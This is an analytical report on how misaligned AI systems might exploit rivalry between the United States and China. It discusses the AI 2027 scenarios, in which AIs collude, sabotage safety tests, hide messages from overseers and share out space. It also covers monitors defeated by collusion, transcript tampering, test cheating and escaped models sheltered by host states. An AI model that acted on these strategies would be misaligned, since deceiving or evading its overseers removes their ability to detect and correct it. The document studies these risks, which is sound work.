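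Tracing an attack to its source may show that an American company's agent broke into a Chinese server, but not whether anyone told it to. For this reason, the players in RAND's exercise wanted one way to find out who owned an AI and another to find out whether the attack was deliberate. Finding out whether it was deliberate usually requires the developer's records of what it asked the agent to do, and the agent may have been able to alter them. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that at least a fifth of the agents in that incident were interested in tampering with their own transcripts. Records kept where the agent can't reach them would be much better evidence.

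The other side must also be able to examine the evidence without relying on its rival's word. METR and OpenAI published their reports on the attack in Chinese as well as English, and a newspaper run by China's Ministry of Science and Technology drew on both at length. The translation took little effort, and it helped that METR was not the company under investigation.

All this works better for attacks than for warnings about an AI's hidden goals. After a break-in, the victim can examine the traces left on its own computers, but a hidden goal may leave no trace until the AI acts on it. The best evidence for a warning would probably come from the inner workings of a leading model, which its developer and government would be most reluctant to show to a rival.

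Shared experience could help with both. A government that has seen several confirmed cases of AI agents acting without orders, including some from its own companies, will no longer start by putting the chance of such a case at 10 per cent. Thorbecke cites a finding by the American company Frontier Security that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, exploited a loophole in its test environment. If the Chinese government had to explain an incident of its own, it might more readily believe an American explanation later.

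But the more often AI agents misbehave, the more plausibly a state caught hacking its rival could blame an AI. To be believed, the accused state would have to do something that a state protecting its spies would avoid, such as handing over the agent's full records and letting the victim's experts question a copy of it. An innocent government might also refuse to do this if the agent was its best model.

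## Cooperation between AI systems on opposite sides

If two rival states both run advanced AI, each may expect its own system to help it against the other's. That is reasonable if the system is aligned, since it would support its government as far as the government wanted. But a misaligned system might not care which country wins. For instance, a Chinese model trained mainly to write code and do research could end up caring about research and not at all about China. It would then have no patriotic reason to oppose an American model, but it would have no reason to be loyal to that model either.

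Nobody has observed AI systems from rival states colluding. OpenAI's agents have shared tips on cheating with one another, but they all came from one company. This section therefore relies on arguments and a few written scenarios.

### Collusion and likeness

Collusion here means that AI systems cooperate, without permission, against the interests of the people they work for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats it as a type of failure alongside conflict and miscoordination, and uses the German petrol market as a case study. Many stations there seem to have started setting prices with software around 2017. Economists found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose about a year after both had adopted the software, but didn't rise if only one had. The programs had probably learned not to undercut each other. Drivers paid more, but the station owners using the software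 profited, so this wasn't collusion in the sense used here. It does suggest that programs can cooperate without exchanging messages.

Two systems can behave alike without cooperating. If both learned in training that a certain excuse satisfies people, both will use it. They are cooperating only if what one does depends on what it expects the other to do.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, gives an example. Researchers suspect that Agent-4 is hiding what it has learned about how AI models work inside. They isolate copies of it saved at different times and ask each the same questions. Every copy claims that the work is too complicated for humans to understand. The copies are similar enough to tell this simple lie without communicating, but they contradict one another when the researchers press for details, because they have had no chance to agree on a more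 elaborate story.

AI systems in rival countries may be more alike than their developers would like. In the group's 2026 scenario, the Chinese model Deep-1 is a retrained copy of Agent-2, an earlier American model that China stole. Distillation from a foreign model might also make two models similar, though less so.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The story in *AI 2027* splits when a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. The Chinese model DeepCent-2 works out what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. The two systems have somewhat different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans.

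Agent-5 then tells the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese systems tell Beijing the same about America. Both governments respond by giving their AIs factories, robots and control over new weapons. In 2029 the AIs propose peace. A jointly designed successor called Consensus-1 will replace them both, and it will supposedly want America and China to flourish. Consensus-1 actually has a mixture of its two designers' goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

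The AIs gain first from the arms race, which gives them an industrial base, and then from the peace, which lets them avoid a war with each other. Officials who watched only for an AI stirring up conflict would have welcomed the treaty.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and the Americans eventually build an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4. They warn China that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned. China suspects a ruse and refuses to let the Americans examine the model's weights, but it runs some tests that Safer-4 designed. DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it sabotaged the tests.

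DeepCent-2 then secretly approaches Safer-4, admits that it does not care about China, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. They agree that Safer-4, which has the stronger country behind it, will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. Consensus-1 will enforce the bargain under cover of a peace treaty. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. A few years later, the AIs help overthrow the Chinese government.

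In *AI 2027*, the Americans know that DeepCent-2 has betrayed its hosts, but they would struggle to prove it. A note in the scenario suggests DeepCent-2 might hide its admission in public writing, using phrases only Safer-4 would understand. American officials would have to take Safer-4's word for it, and Chinese officials don't trust Safer-4. Even a perfect lie detector might not help, since China would reject one built by American AIs, and DeepCent-2 could tamper with a Chinese one.

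Only DeepCent-2 colludes in this ending under the definition above, because Safer-4's government knows about the deal and approves, though that distinction would matter little to the Chinese government.

### How a jointly built successor could bind its makers

AI 2027 describes a bargain between DeepCent-2, a Chinese AI, and Safer-4, an American one. They don't trust each other at all, so they design a third AI, Consensus-1, to keep to the agreement even if it is later ordered or retrained to break it. Factories then make chips that can run only Consensus-1, and the two countries replace their old chips at the same pace.

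If America broke the agreement after both countries had replaced 30 per cent of their chips, it would have to fight the new AI, Consensus-1, on 30 per cent of its own computers as well as everything on the Chinese side. This disadvantage grows as more chips are replaced. Neither side has to find all of the other's hidden data centres beforehand, because Consensus-1 will search for them once it runs on most of the chips.

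This assumes that the designers can give a new AI exactly the goals they intend. If human developers could do that reliably, they would not have built a misaligned AI. The governments can send inspectors to confirm that the new chips are in place, but the inspectors can't verify Consensus-1's goals. So each government accepts Consensus-1 as a guardian on the advice of an AI whose goals it can't verify either.

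### A merger held together by need

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario describes two bargains. The first takes place inside the Chinese company DeepCent, whose staff give Deep-1 the stolen copy of Agent-4 to study. Deep-1, which is also misaligned, starts up a few copies of Agent-4 and secretly talks to them. Agent-4 knows how to make Deep-1 far more capable, and Deep-1 has computers and its developer's trust. The two models form something like a merged firm, with hundreds of thousands of their copies working throughout DeepCent's research.

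Each AI system would like to cooperate for as long as it is useful and then seize power alone. But neither is able to seize power alone, and without the other each would probably end up powerless against the United States. The merger can therefore last without a promise, as long as both remain too weak to leave.

That condition may not last, because Agent-4 contributes by teaching Deep-1, which needs it less as it learns. In the story Deep-1, now renamed Deep-2, nearly catches up within a month, and the partnership survives because Agent-4 soon has host states of its own to contribute. If Agent-4 had stayed inside DeepCent, Deep-2 would have had much less reason to keep sharing.

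Kokotajlo wrote that he had not thought carefully about what two misaligned AIs would do in this position until his colleague wrote the scenario. The subject has evidently received little study, even from professional AI forecasters.

### Three quarters of space

By December, Deep-2 and Agent-4 have weapons and hosts, but they have to act before Elara-3, the aligned American model, surpasses them, which will happen soon. The two offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for a share of space. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 will get 25 per cent, and Elara-3 will manage the other 25 per cent on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the Chinese government trusts it.

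The side that would probably lose a war gets three quarters, which seems strange. The scenario's explanation is that Elara-3 wants to prevent deaths and, like the people it represents, would rather have a small share for certain than gamble on a large one. The misaligned AIs are closer to caring only about the average outcome.

As an example with invented figures, suppose people value all of space at 100, a quarter of it at 95, and losing everything at 0. If they have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, fighting is worth 90 to them before they count the dead, so they would be better off with a quarter of space. The misaligned AIs value every part of space equally and expect 10 per cent of it on average from a war, so they would accept any larger share.

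On these figures, Elara-3 gave away too much. It could have offered the other two 15 per cent, and they should have accepted. Almost any division would have been better for both sides than war, so the 25 per cent reflects an assumption about who bargains harder. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the aligned system is in a fairly similar position and gets most of space.

Elara-3 tells the White House everything, and the other two tell their hosts only about a treaty to limit AI. A new system, Consensus-1, will enforce both the treaty and the secret division. Its chips take nearly a year to make, so governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power in the meantime. Even at the end, the AIs are "not entirely confident" that Consensus-1 will honour their deal.

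All three stories include a jointly built successor, but they come from one group of people, so they don't count as three independent pieces of evidence. The 2026 scenario's author says he took the idea from *AI 2027*. He first tried an ending without a joint successor and another in which the successor protected the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. He doesn't know whether this reveals something about the world or just his lack of imagination.

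### The argument for an alliance against humans

Some people hope to keep control of misaligned AIs by playing them off against each other. Humans would then be the outsider that gains from a quarrel. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay from an online forum, argues that the AIs would see through this and unite. Together with the scenarios, it suggests an argument with three premises:

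1. Each AI expects to do badly if it acts alone.
2. The AIs can make agreements with each other that humans can neither join nor police.
3. Humans stand in the way of both AIs, and cannot offer either one as much as the other can.

The essay's main idea is that powerful parties communicate with each other faster and better than they do with the weak. In its example, a member of a small tribe tries to exploit the hatred between two colonial powers by offering to lead one to valuable resources and help it trap the other. But the two powers meet far more often with each other than with him. One uses his offer to gain an advantage in another negotiation, the other guesses what is happening and makes a better offer, and they divide his land between them. The essay compares this to offering an AI two extra paperclips for good work while the AI is negotiating over the galaxy.

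History gives some support to both sides. European powers that distrusted one another met in Berlin in 1884 and agreed on rules for claiming African territory, without any African state taking part. But as one reader of the essay objected, colonial powers also fought each other constantly, and a people's fate could depend on which power it allied with. Menelik II of Ethiopia obtained rifles from both France and Italy, and in 1896 his army defeated the Italians at Adwa. His success depended on having an army and understanding his rivals well, and people dealing with superintelligent AIs might have no equivalent of either.

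The premise that each AI would do badly alone is more plausible for a weak system than for a strong one. An AI close to taking over by itself would have to share its gains with any ally. In the race ending, it isn't obvious why Agent-5 needs the less capable DeepCent-2. One possible reason, which Gatlen gives in *AI 2027 Response*, is that DeepCent-2 might get China to threaten or bomb American data centres, or persuade the world to shut down both AIs. Gatlen thinks DeepCent-2 would more likely than not have enough influence to make a deal worthwhile.

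### Could the AIs trust each other?

AIs might be able to trust each other by inspecting each other's code or building a successor that both can verify. But two companies on opposite sides of the Pacific would be trying hard to keep each other's systems out. In the merger, Deep-1 can examine Agent-4 only because Chinese hackers stole Agent-4's weights, and Agent-4 cannot examine Deep-1. In *AI 2027*, the AIs can design a successor together because the governments agreed to it. Much of the AIs' supposed ability to trust each other therefore depends on what humans let them do.

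A stronger AI might also deceive a weaker one. Gatlen compares this to the market for used cars, where a buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only a low price. DeepCent-2 would want extra compensation for the risk that Agent-5 was cheating, perhaps more than Agent-5 would give. The two AIs would also have to extract their values and combine them in a new system before anyone noticed, and Gatlen doubts that a model's values can be separated from the rest of it so easily. He even doubts that Agent-4 would willingly build Agent-5, since it couldn't be sure its successor would share its goals. Such an AI would have even more reason to worry about a successor that a foreign AI had helped design.

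Gatlen suggests a lottery as a simpler arrangement. Suppose a fight would destroy both AIs half the time, with Agent-5 winning 40 per cent of the time and DeepCent-2 winning 10 per cent. They could instead draw lots, with Agent-5 having an 80 per cent chance of winning and DeepCent-2 a 20 per cent chance, and the loser would delete itself. This would double each AI's chance of winning. But the loser would want to break the agreement, and no stronger power exists to enforce it.

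The essay also proposes that very capable AIs could cooperate without an agreement. They would all have learned to reason well, and good reasoners facing the same choice would make the same decision, so each could treat its own choice as a guide to what the others would do. This reasoning works for two identical programs in identical positions, but if an American and a Chinese system have different goals, the best choice for one may not be the best for the other, however well both reason.

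### Informing on the other side

Either AI could also betray the other to humans. In a simple example, two misaligned AIs each get 3 points if both keep quiet. If only one informs on the other, it gets 5, because humans trust it and shut down its rival, which gets 0. If both inform, each gets 1. Each AI does better by informing, whatever the other does, so collusion should collapse.

According to the essay, similar reasoners would expect to make the same choice. An AI that is 80 per cent sure of this has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 from keeping quiet and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 from informing. Informing is better if the AI is less than about 71 per cent sure. Some people reject this calculation because keeping quiet doesn't cause the other AI to keep quiet.

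Rivalry between states makes it less attractive for one AI to inform on another. If both AIs work for one company, an informer can take its evidence to people who are able to check it and switch off the other system. An American AI that informs on a Chinese one can tell only the US government, which cannot switch off the Chinese system, and the Chinese government will suspect a trick if the US passes on the warning. If informing would otherwise be worth 5 to an AI and continuing to cooperate is worth 3, rivalry might reduce the value of informing to 2. Each AI would then do best to keep quiet as long as it expected the other to do so. Governments that refuse to believe each other's warnings therefore protect collusion between their AIs, even if neither AI planned it.

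Aligned AIs are a further obstacle to an alliance between misaligned ones. Another reader of the essay thought that AIs with some concern for people would side with humanity, and that the misaligned ones would form an opposing coalition that might later break up. In the 2026 scenario, the aligned AI has human support and the advantage of telling the truth. The misaligned AIs, however, can do harm that an aligned one would avoid, and can act without anyone's permission.

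An aligned AI sides with particular people. Safer-4 and Elara-3 both work for the United States, and both make deals with misaligned AIs that harm the countries hosting those AIs. A government that runs a misaligned AI might therefore lose out even if its rival's AI is completely honest with the rival.

### When AI systems watch each other

Developers may use one AI to watch another because people cannot read everything a fast and capable system produces. How well this works depends heavily on whether the AIs collude. Suppose an honest watcher misses one dangerous act in ten, different watchers' mistakes are unrelated, and when collusion happens, every watcher joins in and reports nothing. The table shows how often a dangerous act would go unnoticed.

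| Chance of collusion | One watcher | Two watchers | Three watchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 37% | 30.7% | 30.1% |

If the systems never collude, each extra watcher cuts the failure rate to a tenth of what it was. If they collude 30 per cent of the time, the failure rate can't fall below 30 per cent however many watchers there are, so a second watcher helps somewhat and a third is almost useless.

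The table makes the pessimistic assumption that if one watcher colludes, they all do. If each decided separately, with a 30 per cent chance of colluding, all three would fail only about 5 per cent of the time. Watchers trained in the same way are less likely to decide separately, and they may overlook the same things even without colluding. In *AI 2027*, the older and weaker Agent-3 reports its suspicions about Agent-4. Agent-4 later has to watch Agent-5, which it built for its own purposes, and helps to hide what Agent-5 is doing.

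The best monitor for an AI system would therefore be another system that was trained differently and has nothing to gain from the first one's success. A rival state's AI might meet both conditions, unless it was developed from a stolen copy of the first system. But to monitor that system, it would need the kind of access that governments try hardest to deny each other.

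## Why one developer or one state may be unable to contain the system

A company that finds a misaligned model on its own computers can switch it off the same day. Containing the model is harder once other people hold copies, and much harder when those people answer to different governments, even if the model has become no more capable.

### From one company to several governments

At first, every copy of the model is in its developer's data centres. Managers can order a shutdown, and engineers can check that no copy is still running. The developer may overlook the problem or be reluctant to give up a profitable product, but it doesn't need anyone else's agreement to shut the model down.

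If three companies in one country trained similar models with the same flaw, the first to withdraw its model would lose customers to the other two, so each might wait. Their government could solve this by ordering all three to stop at once and sending inspectors to check that they have. The United States showed that a government can overrule an AI company at short notice when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

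Some evidence that companies need this push comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, in which players acted as governments and technology companies. The companies usually raced one another, and they often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Governments brought about most of the cooperation, by nationalising companies in China or forming partnerships with them in the United States.

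*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state, yet states have no central authority above them. The harm can cross borders, but no authority can make a government prevent it.

| Where the copies are | Who can order a shutdown | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Its managers | Its engineers |
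| Several companies in one country | Their government | That government's inspectors |
| Several countries | Each government, on its own territory | Foreign inspectors, if the host admits them |

The escape of a model's weights is irreversible, even if hostile governments later sign an agreement, because nobody can be sure of getting back every copy. A host that agrees to delete the model can let inspectors watch it wipe a disk, but it can't prove that it has no other copies. A developer that publishes its weights has the same problem. Thefts of weights or of secret training methods were among the most common events in the 43 games.

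Even a government with full authority over its own companies may decline to use it to contain the system, because foreign companies would carry on developing AI. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

### An island with one low wall

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the weakest-link problem in a 1983 article, *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*. He imagined an island where each citizen owns a stretch of coast and builds a sea wall on it. In a storm the sea comes over the lowest wall, so the island is only as safe as that wall. In a best-shot problem, only the best effort counts. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, for example, a single hit is enough.

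Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about the sea wall. A citizen who builds a low wall floods his own land as well as everyone else's, so he has a good reason to build as high as his neighbours do. A state that hosts a misaligned AI has less reason to match other states' precautions. It gets weapons designs or intelligence that the others have forgone, and its officials may believe that the AI will never cause a disaster.

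In both cases, effort beyond the lowest level that any participant makes is wasted. A state that switches off its copies while a neighbour keeps running them loses a useful system and gains little safety. Its willingness to act therefore depends on how much it trusts the least reliable of the other states.

A state that refuses to contain the system need not be reckless. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when many actors judge separately whether something is safe and any one of them can go ahead alone. Suppose 20 governments estimate how dangerous a model is, and their estimates are right on average. The government most likely to host the model is the one whose experts have underestimated the danger most. Rendall and colleagues apply the idea to developers, and cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed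 safety concerns.

### Twenty possible hosts

In an earlier example, each of 30 governments had a 5 per cent chance of accepting the AI's offer. If only 20 states could host the system, and each had the same chance of accepting, the probability that all of them would refuse would be 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

This figure again assumes that the decisions are independent, but a crisis would affect many of the states at once. Suppose that each state refuses with probability 0.99 in calm times, which prevail 90 per cent of the time, and with probability 0.59 in a crisis. The average is still 0.95, but the chance that all 20 refuse rises to about 74 per cent. In a crisis, however, about eight of the 20 would accept, so governments that expected one stubborn host would face a bloc.

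Sanctions and inspections also make states more likely to refuse. If they raise each of 20 states' probability of refusing from 0.95 to 0.99, the chance that all 20 refuse rises from 36 to 82 per cent. But sanctions have the least effect on states that are already under them. If 19 states refuse with probability 0.99 and one isolated state with probability 0.5, the chance that all refuse is only 41 per cent, and more pressure on the 19 could raise it to at most 50 per cent.

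Hosts also differ in how useful they would be to the AI. If only five of the 20 have enough computing power to get much work out of the model, the chance that all five refuse is 77 per cent. A copy running on a few hundred chips in a poor country has survived, but it may not be able to do much, and other governments might reasonably decide to tolerate it, at least for a while. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The same trend would make a small host more useful to an AI that could wait.

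A powerful state could also try to stop the host by force. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, which could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. If one state could disable every copy this way, it could contain the system even if some hosts refused to cooperate. But sabotage would probably work better against a large training project than against a finished model, which needs fewer machines and can move between them.

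Forcing a state to give up an AI is also far more dangerous when that state has nuclear weapons. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers whether China could stop the United States from unilaterally building superintelligence. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the Americans succeeded. If China did expect this, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that it would sabotage the American project badly enough to delay it by at least six months, and then 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give China about a 25 per cent chance of success. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, but they suggest that nobody should count on forcing a superpower to give up an AI it wants to keep.

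### Safe havens for ransomware gangs

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many ransomware gangs have worked from Russia. They mostly spare Russian companies, and some of their programs shut down on computers set to Russian. The Russian authorities have mostly left the gangs alone.

In May 2021 a ransomware gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which then shut down a pipeline carrying nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. President Biden pressed Vladimir Putin to act against such groups. In January 2022 the Russian security service arrested members of another gang, REvil, and said the United States had asked it to. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and this cooperation soon ended. Russia had been able to arrest the gang all along, but its willingness to do so depended on its relations with the United States,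 which had little to do with ransomware.

Other governments have had some success without Russian help. In February 2024 a British-led operation seized the website and servers of LockBit, one of the largest gangs. LockBit had a new site within days, although the operation had damaged its business and its reputation among criminals. Investigators later named its leader, a Russian, but could not arrest him in Russia. Outsiders can weaken a group in a safe haven, but they have difficulty eliminating it.

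A misaligned AI would be more dangerous to its host than a ransomware gang is to Russia, so governments should be warier of sheltering one, but it could also offer a host far more. A gang has to attack people to make money, and every attack gives foreign governments another reason to pursue it. An AI that defended its host's networks in exchange for shelter might give them no such reason for years.

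### What the racing models add and omit

Several researchers have used game theory to study why people who see AI as dangerous might still race to build it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between development teams. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's *s* determines how likely that team is to avoid a disaster, which would leave every team with a payoff of 0.

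If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. When *e* is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If it took more care, the other team would cut its precautions and overtake it. When *e* is 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the risk falls to 40 per cent. When *e* is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams could increase the danger and, surprisingly, so could better information about one another's progress.

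*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race between two identical countries. Each either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates and neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers misuse, war and loss of control. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half.

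As an example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.25. The table shows what one country can expect.

| This country | Its rival | Expected payoff if *c* = 10 | Expected payoff if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Baseline | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline | Accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 30, a country does better by accelerating only if its rival accelerates too, so both can stay at the baseline if each trusts the other to stay there. The general condition for a prisoner's dilemma is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*. In this example the left side is 20.

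If a country is sure that its rival will accelerate, even a very large *c* will not stop it from doing the same, because it will bear *c* either way. The result is only as safe as the less careful country makes it, as with the sea wall. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which the winner's advantage is so large that players race however big the shared catastrophe would be.

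Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation can then survive even in a prisoner's dilemma, if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development benefits both countries more in the meantime than a mutual rush. Each country holds back because cheating would set off a permanent race. That threat deters cheating only if the other country would notice, and a copied model is easier to hide than a programme to build a new one.

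Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a more hopeful result. They consider states that care above all about survival and could race to build a superintelligence able to defeat any army. People who favour a race usually assume AI this powerful, and Katzke and Futerman reply that it could also defeat the army of the state that built it. An AI so far ahead of everything else would probably have improved very quickly, leaving little time to work out how to control it. A race might also provoke a war, and winning the race could give a few people unchecked power at home.

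Katzke and Futerman describe the AI race between states as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* can expect 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. They therefore think that inspections could make an agreement work even if they were far from perfect. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

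The threshold is only 11 per cent because a state gains so little by racing alone. If it gained 9 instead of 2, it would hold back only when *q* was above 50 per cent. On the earlier figures, a state in a group of 20 should think it 38 per cent likely that the other 19 will all refuse to host the AI. If one defector is enough to spoil the agreement, the state would hold back with a threshold of 11 per cent but not with one of 50.

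Root models a game between the United States and China in which the payoff is at first economic growth. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeated rounds, the option of striking first and the chance of powerful new weapons all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation to limit the spread of the technology becomes possible only when he adds the mounting risks mentioned earlier.

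In all these models, the AI is a prize or a risk rather than a player. Abraham and colleagues, for example, treat the cost *c* as a fixed number that both governments know. A misaligned AI would have reasons to change what they believe about it. If the true cost is 30 but the AI passes its safety tests and convinces both governments that it is 10, it turns a situation in which they could cooperate into a prisoner's dilemma. If it can't hide the danger, it can try to persuade each government that the other has already accelerated. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, it could make the teams hate losing more. To do any of this, the AI would need only to influence what officials read.

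The models also end when someone wins, though the attempt to contain the winner's AI may have only just begun by then. They don't cover the case where a government comes second and then takes in that AI.

### A common enemy should unite rivals

A strong objection to this argument is that governments compete because they fear one another, and they would fear an AI that had escaped human control even more.

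The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states usually band together against whichever power threatens them most, which is not always the strongest. He held that the threat depends on a state's total power, how close it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive it seems. This explains why Western Europe allied with the United States during the Cold War against the Soviet Union, which was the weaker superpower but was nearer and looked more dangerous.

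An escaped AI could score highly on every count. Its power might be growing quickly, it could be inside computer networks in every country, and it could attack by hacking. The only thing governments would know about its intentions is that its makers had not chosen them. The host state would have the most to fear, because the AI would be working inside its ministries.

Bitter enemies have united against smaller threats. Britain and the United States allied with the Soviet Union against Germany in 1941, though both had opposed communism since 1917. In China, the Nationalists and Communists stopped a ten-year civil war in 1937 to fight Japan. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox and donated large amounts of vaccine, and an American led the campaign for most of its final decade. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Smallpox was also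 a weakest-link problem, since one country with the disease could have reinfected all the others.

The players in RAND's exercise also sought China's cooperation as soon as they learned that a rogue AI was behind the attacks. Governments would only have to agree on one task, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in eradicating smallpox.

The same cases show how much distrust can remain inside such a coalition. Japan had occupied Manchuria for more than five years before the Chinese parties agreed to fight it together. In January 1941 Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army that was supposed to be on their side, and both parties held back forces for the civil war that followed. After smallpox was eradicated, the United States and the Soviet Union both kept samples of the virus. Ken Alibek, who had helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said that the Soviet Union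 had stored tons of the virus for use in war. Two governments might similarly agree to delete a misaligned AI and each keep a copy in case the other did. Unlike a stored virus, the AI could look for a way to escape if anyone switched it on.

States also pass the buck, which means leaving others to stop a shared enemy. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped somebody else would do most of the fighting against Germany. A state can't leave others to shut down its own copy of an AI, because nobody else can do it. But it can leave them to pay for inspections, enforce sanctions and risk a confrontation with any state that hosts the AI. If they all do this, governments that refuse to host the AI may still do nothing about the one state that accepts it.

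Katzke and Futerman explain why even a threat to human survival might not change this. They respond to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that no state can outlive humanity, so governments that care about survival ought to remove any threat to humanity. They reply that a government might be able to do so only by exposing itself to a more likely danger. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, with results that Washington considers just as bad. The United States will then go ahead. Both governments could reason this way while sincerely fearing the AI.

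The objection also assumes that states will recognize the enemy. Walt's theory is about how threatening a power looks, and a cautious AI could try to look harmless. Prussia fought Denmark in 1864 with Austria's help, then Austria itself in 1866 and France in 1870, and no coalition formed to stop it. Otto von Bismarck, who directed Prussian policy, kept each war limited and gave the states he was not fighting reasons to stay out. An AI might similarly be very useful to two or three governments, do nothing to alarm the rest, and leave them to argue over whether the warnings about it were sincere.

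The objection is strongest against an AI that attacks openly before it can survive the response. It is much weaker against one that behaves as a good product would, though good behaviour limits how quickly the AI can gather power. Investigators might find any secret approach it makes to an official or any copy it hides in a data centre. A coalition that forms late can still win if the AI has not yet made itself hard to remove.

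### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The argument so far assumes an intense rivalry over AI, but some experts doubt that it exists in the form Americans usually describe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that some of these actors probably believe it and others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat.

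Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and behaviour do not obviously suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced model.

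Public behaviour can't settle the matter, because a government with a secret programme would also try to look relaxed. In the Intelligence Rising games, players raced and companies usually sided with their own governments, but this is weak evidence because the designers set out to explore a race.

If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the two countries with the most AI computing power have less reason to fear each other's progress than they do in the models. In the RAND model, the gap between *A* and *B* would be smaller, and so would the temptation to accelerate. Beijing would be less interested in an AI that offered itself as the way to win the race. The two governments might also find it easier to agree to refuse such an AI, leaving it only hosts with much less computing power.

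Even so, a state could want a misaligned AI without racing to build superintelligence. Without such a race, China and the United States would still distrust each other over Taiwan, trade and espionage, and both would value a system that could break into the other's networks. A country that mainly wants to use AI might be especially interested in a finished model that someone else had paid to develop.

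The race could also become real because people believe in it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to join in if Americans keep insisting that the race has begun. A misaligned AI advising either government could then keep repeating a story that many people in Washington already believe, without needing to invent a rivalry.

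## What current AI systems have shown

An AI would need several abilities to exploit a rivalry between states, and researchers can test each one separately. It would have to persuade people, work out what its opponents believe, and make alliances and break them when that helps it. It might also have to coordinate with other AI systems. Besides these abilities, it would need a long-term goal of its own and a willingness to act outside its authorised limits.

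We know more about current AI systems' abilities than about their willingness to use them without being told to, because in most experiments researchers give a model a goal and measure how well it does. A model that lies well in a game that rewards lying might never lie to its developer.

### Persuading people

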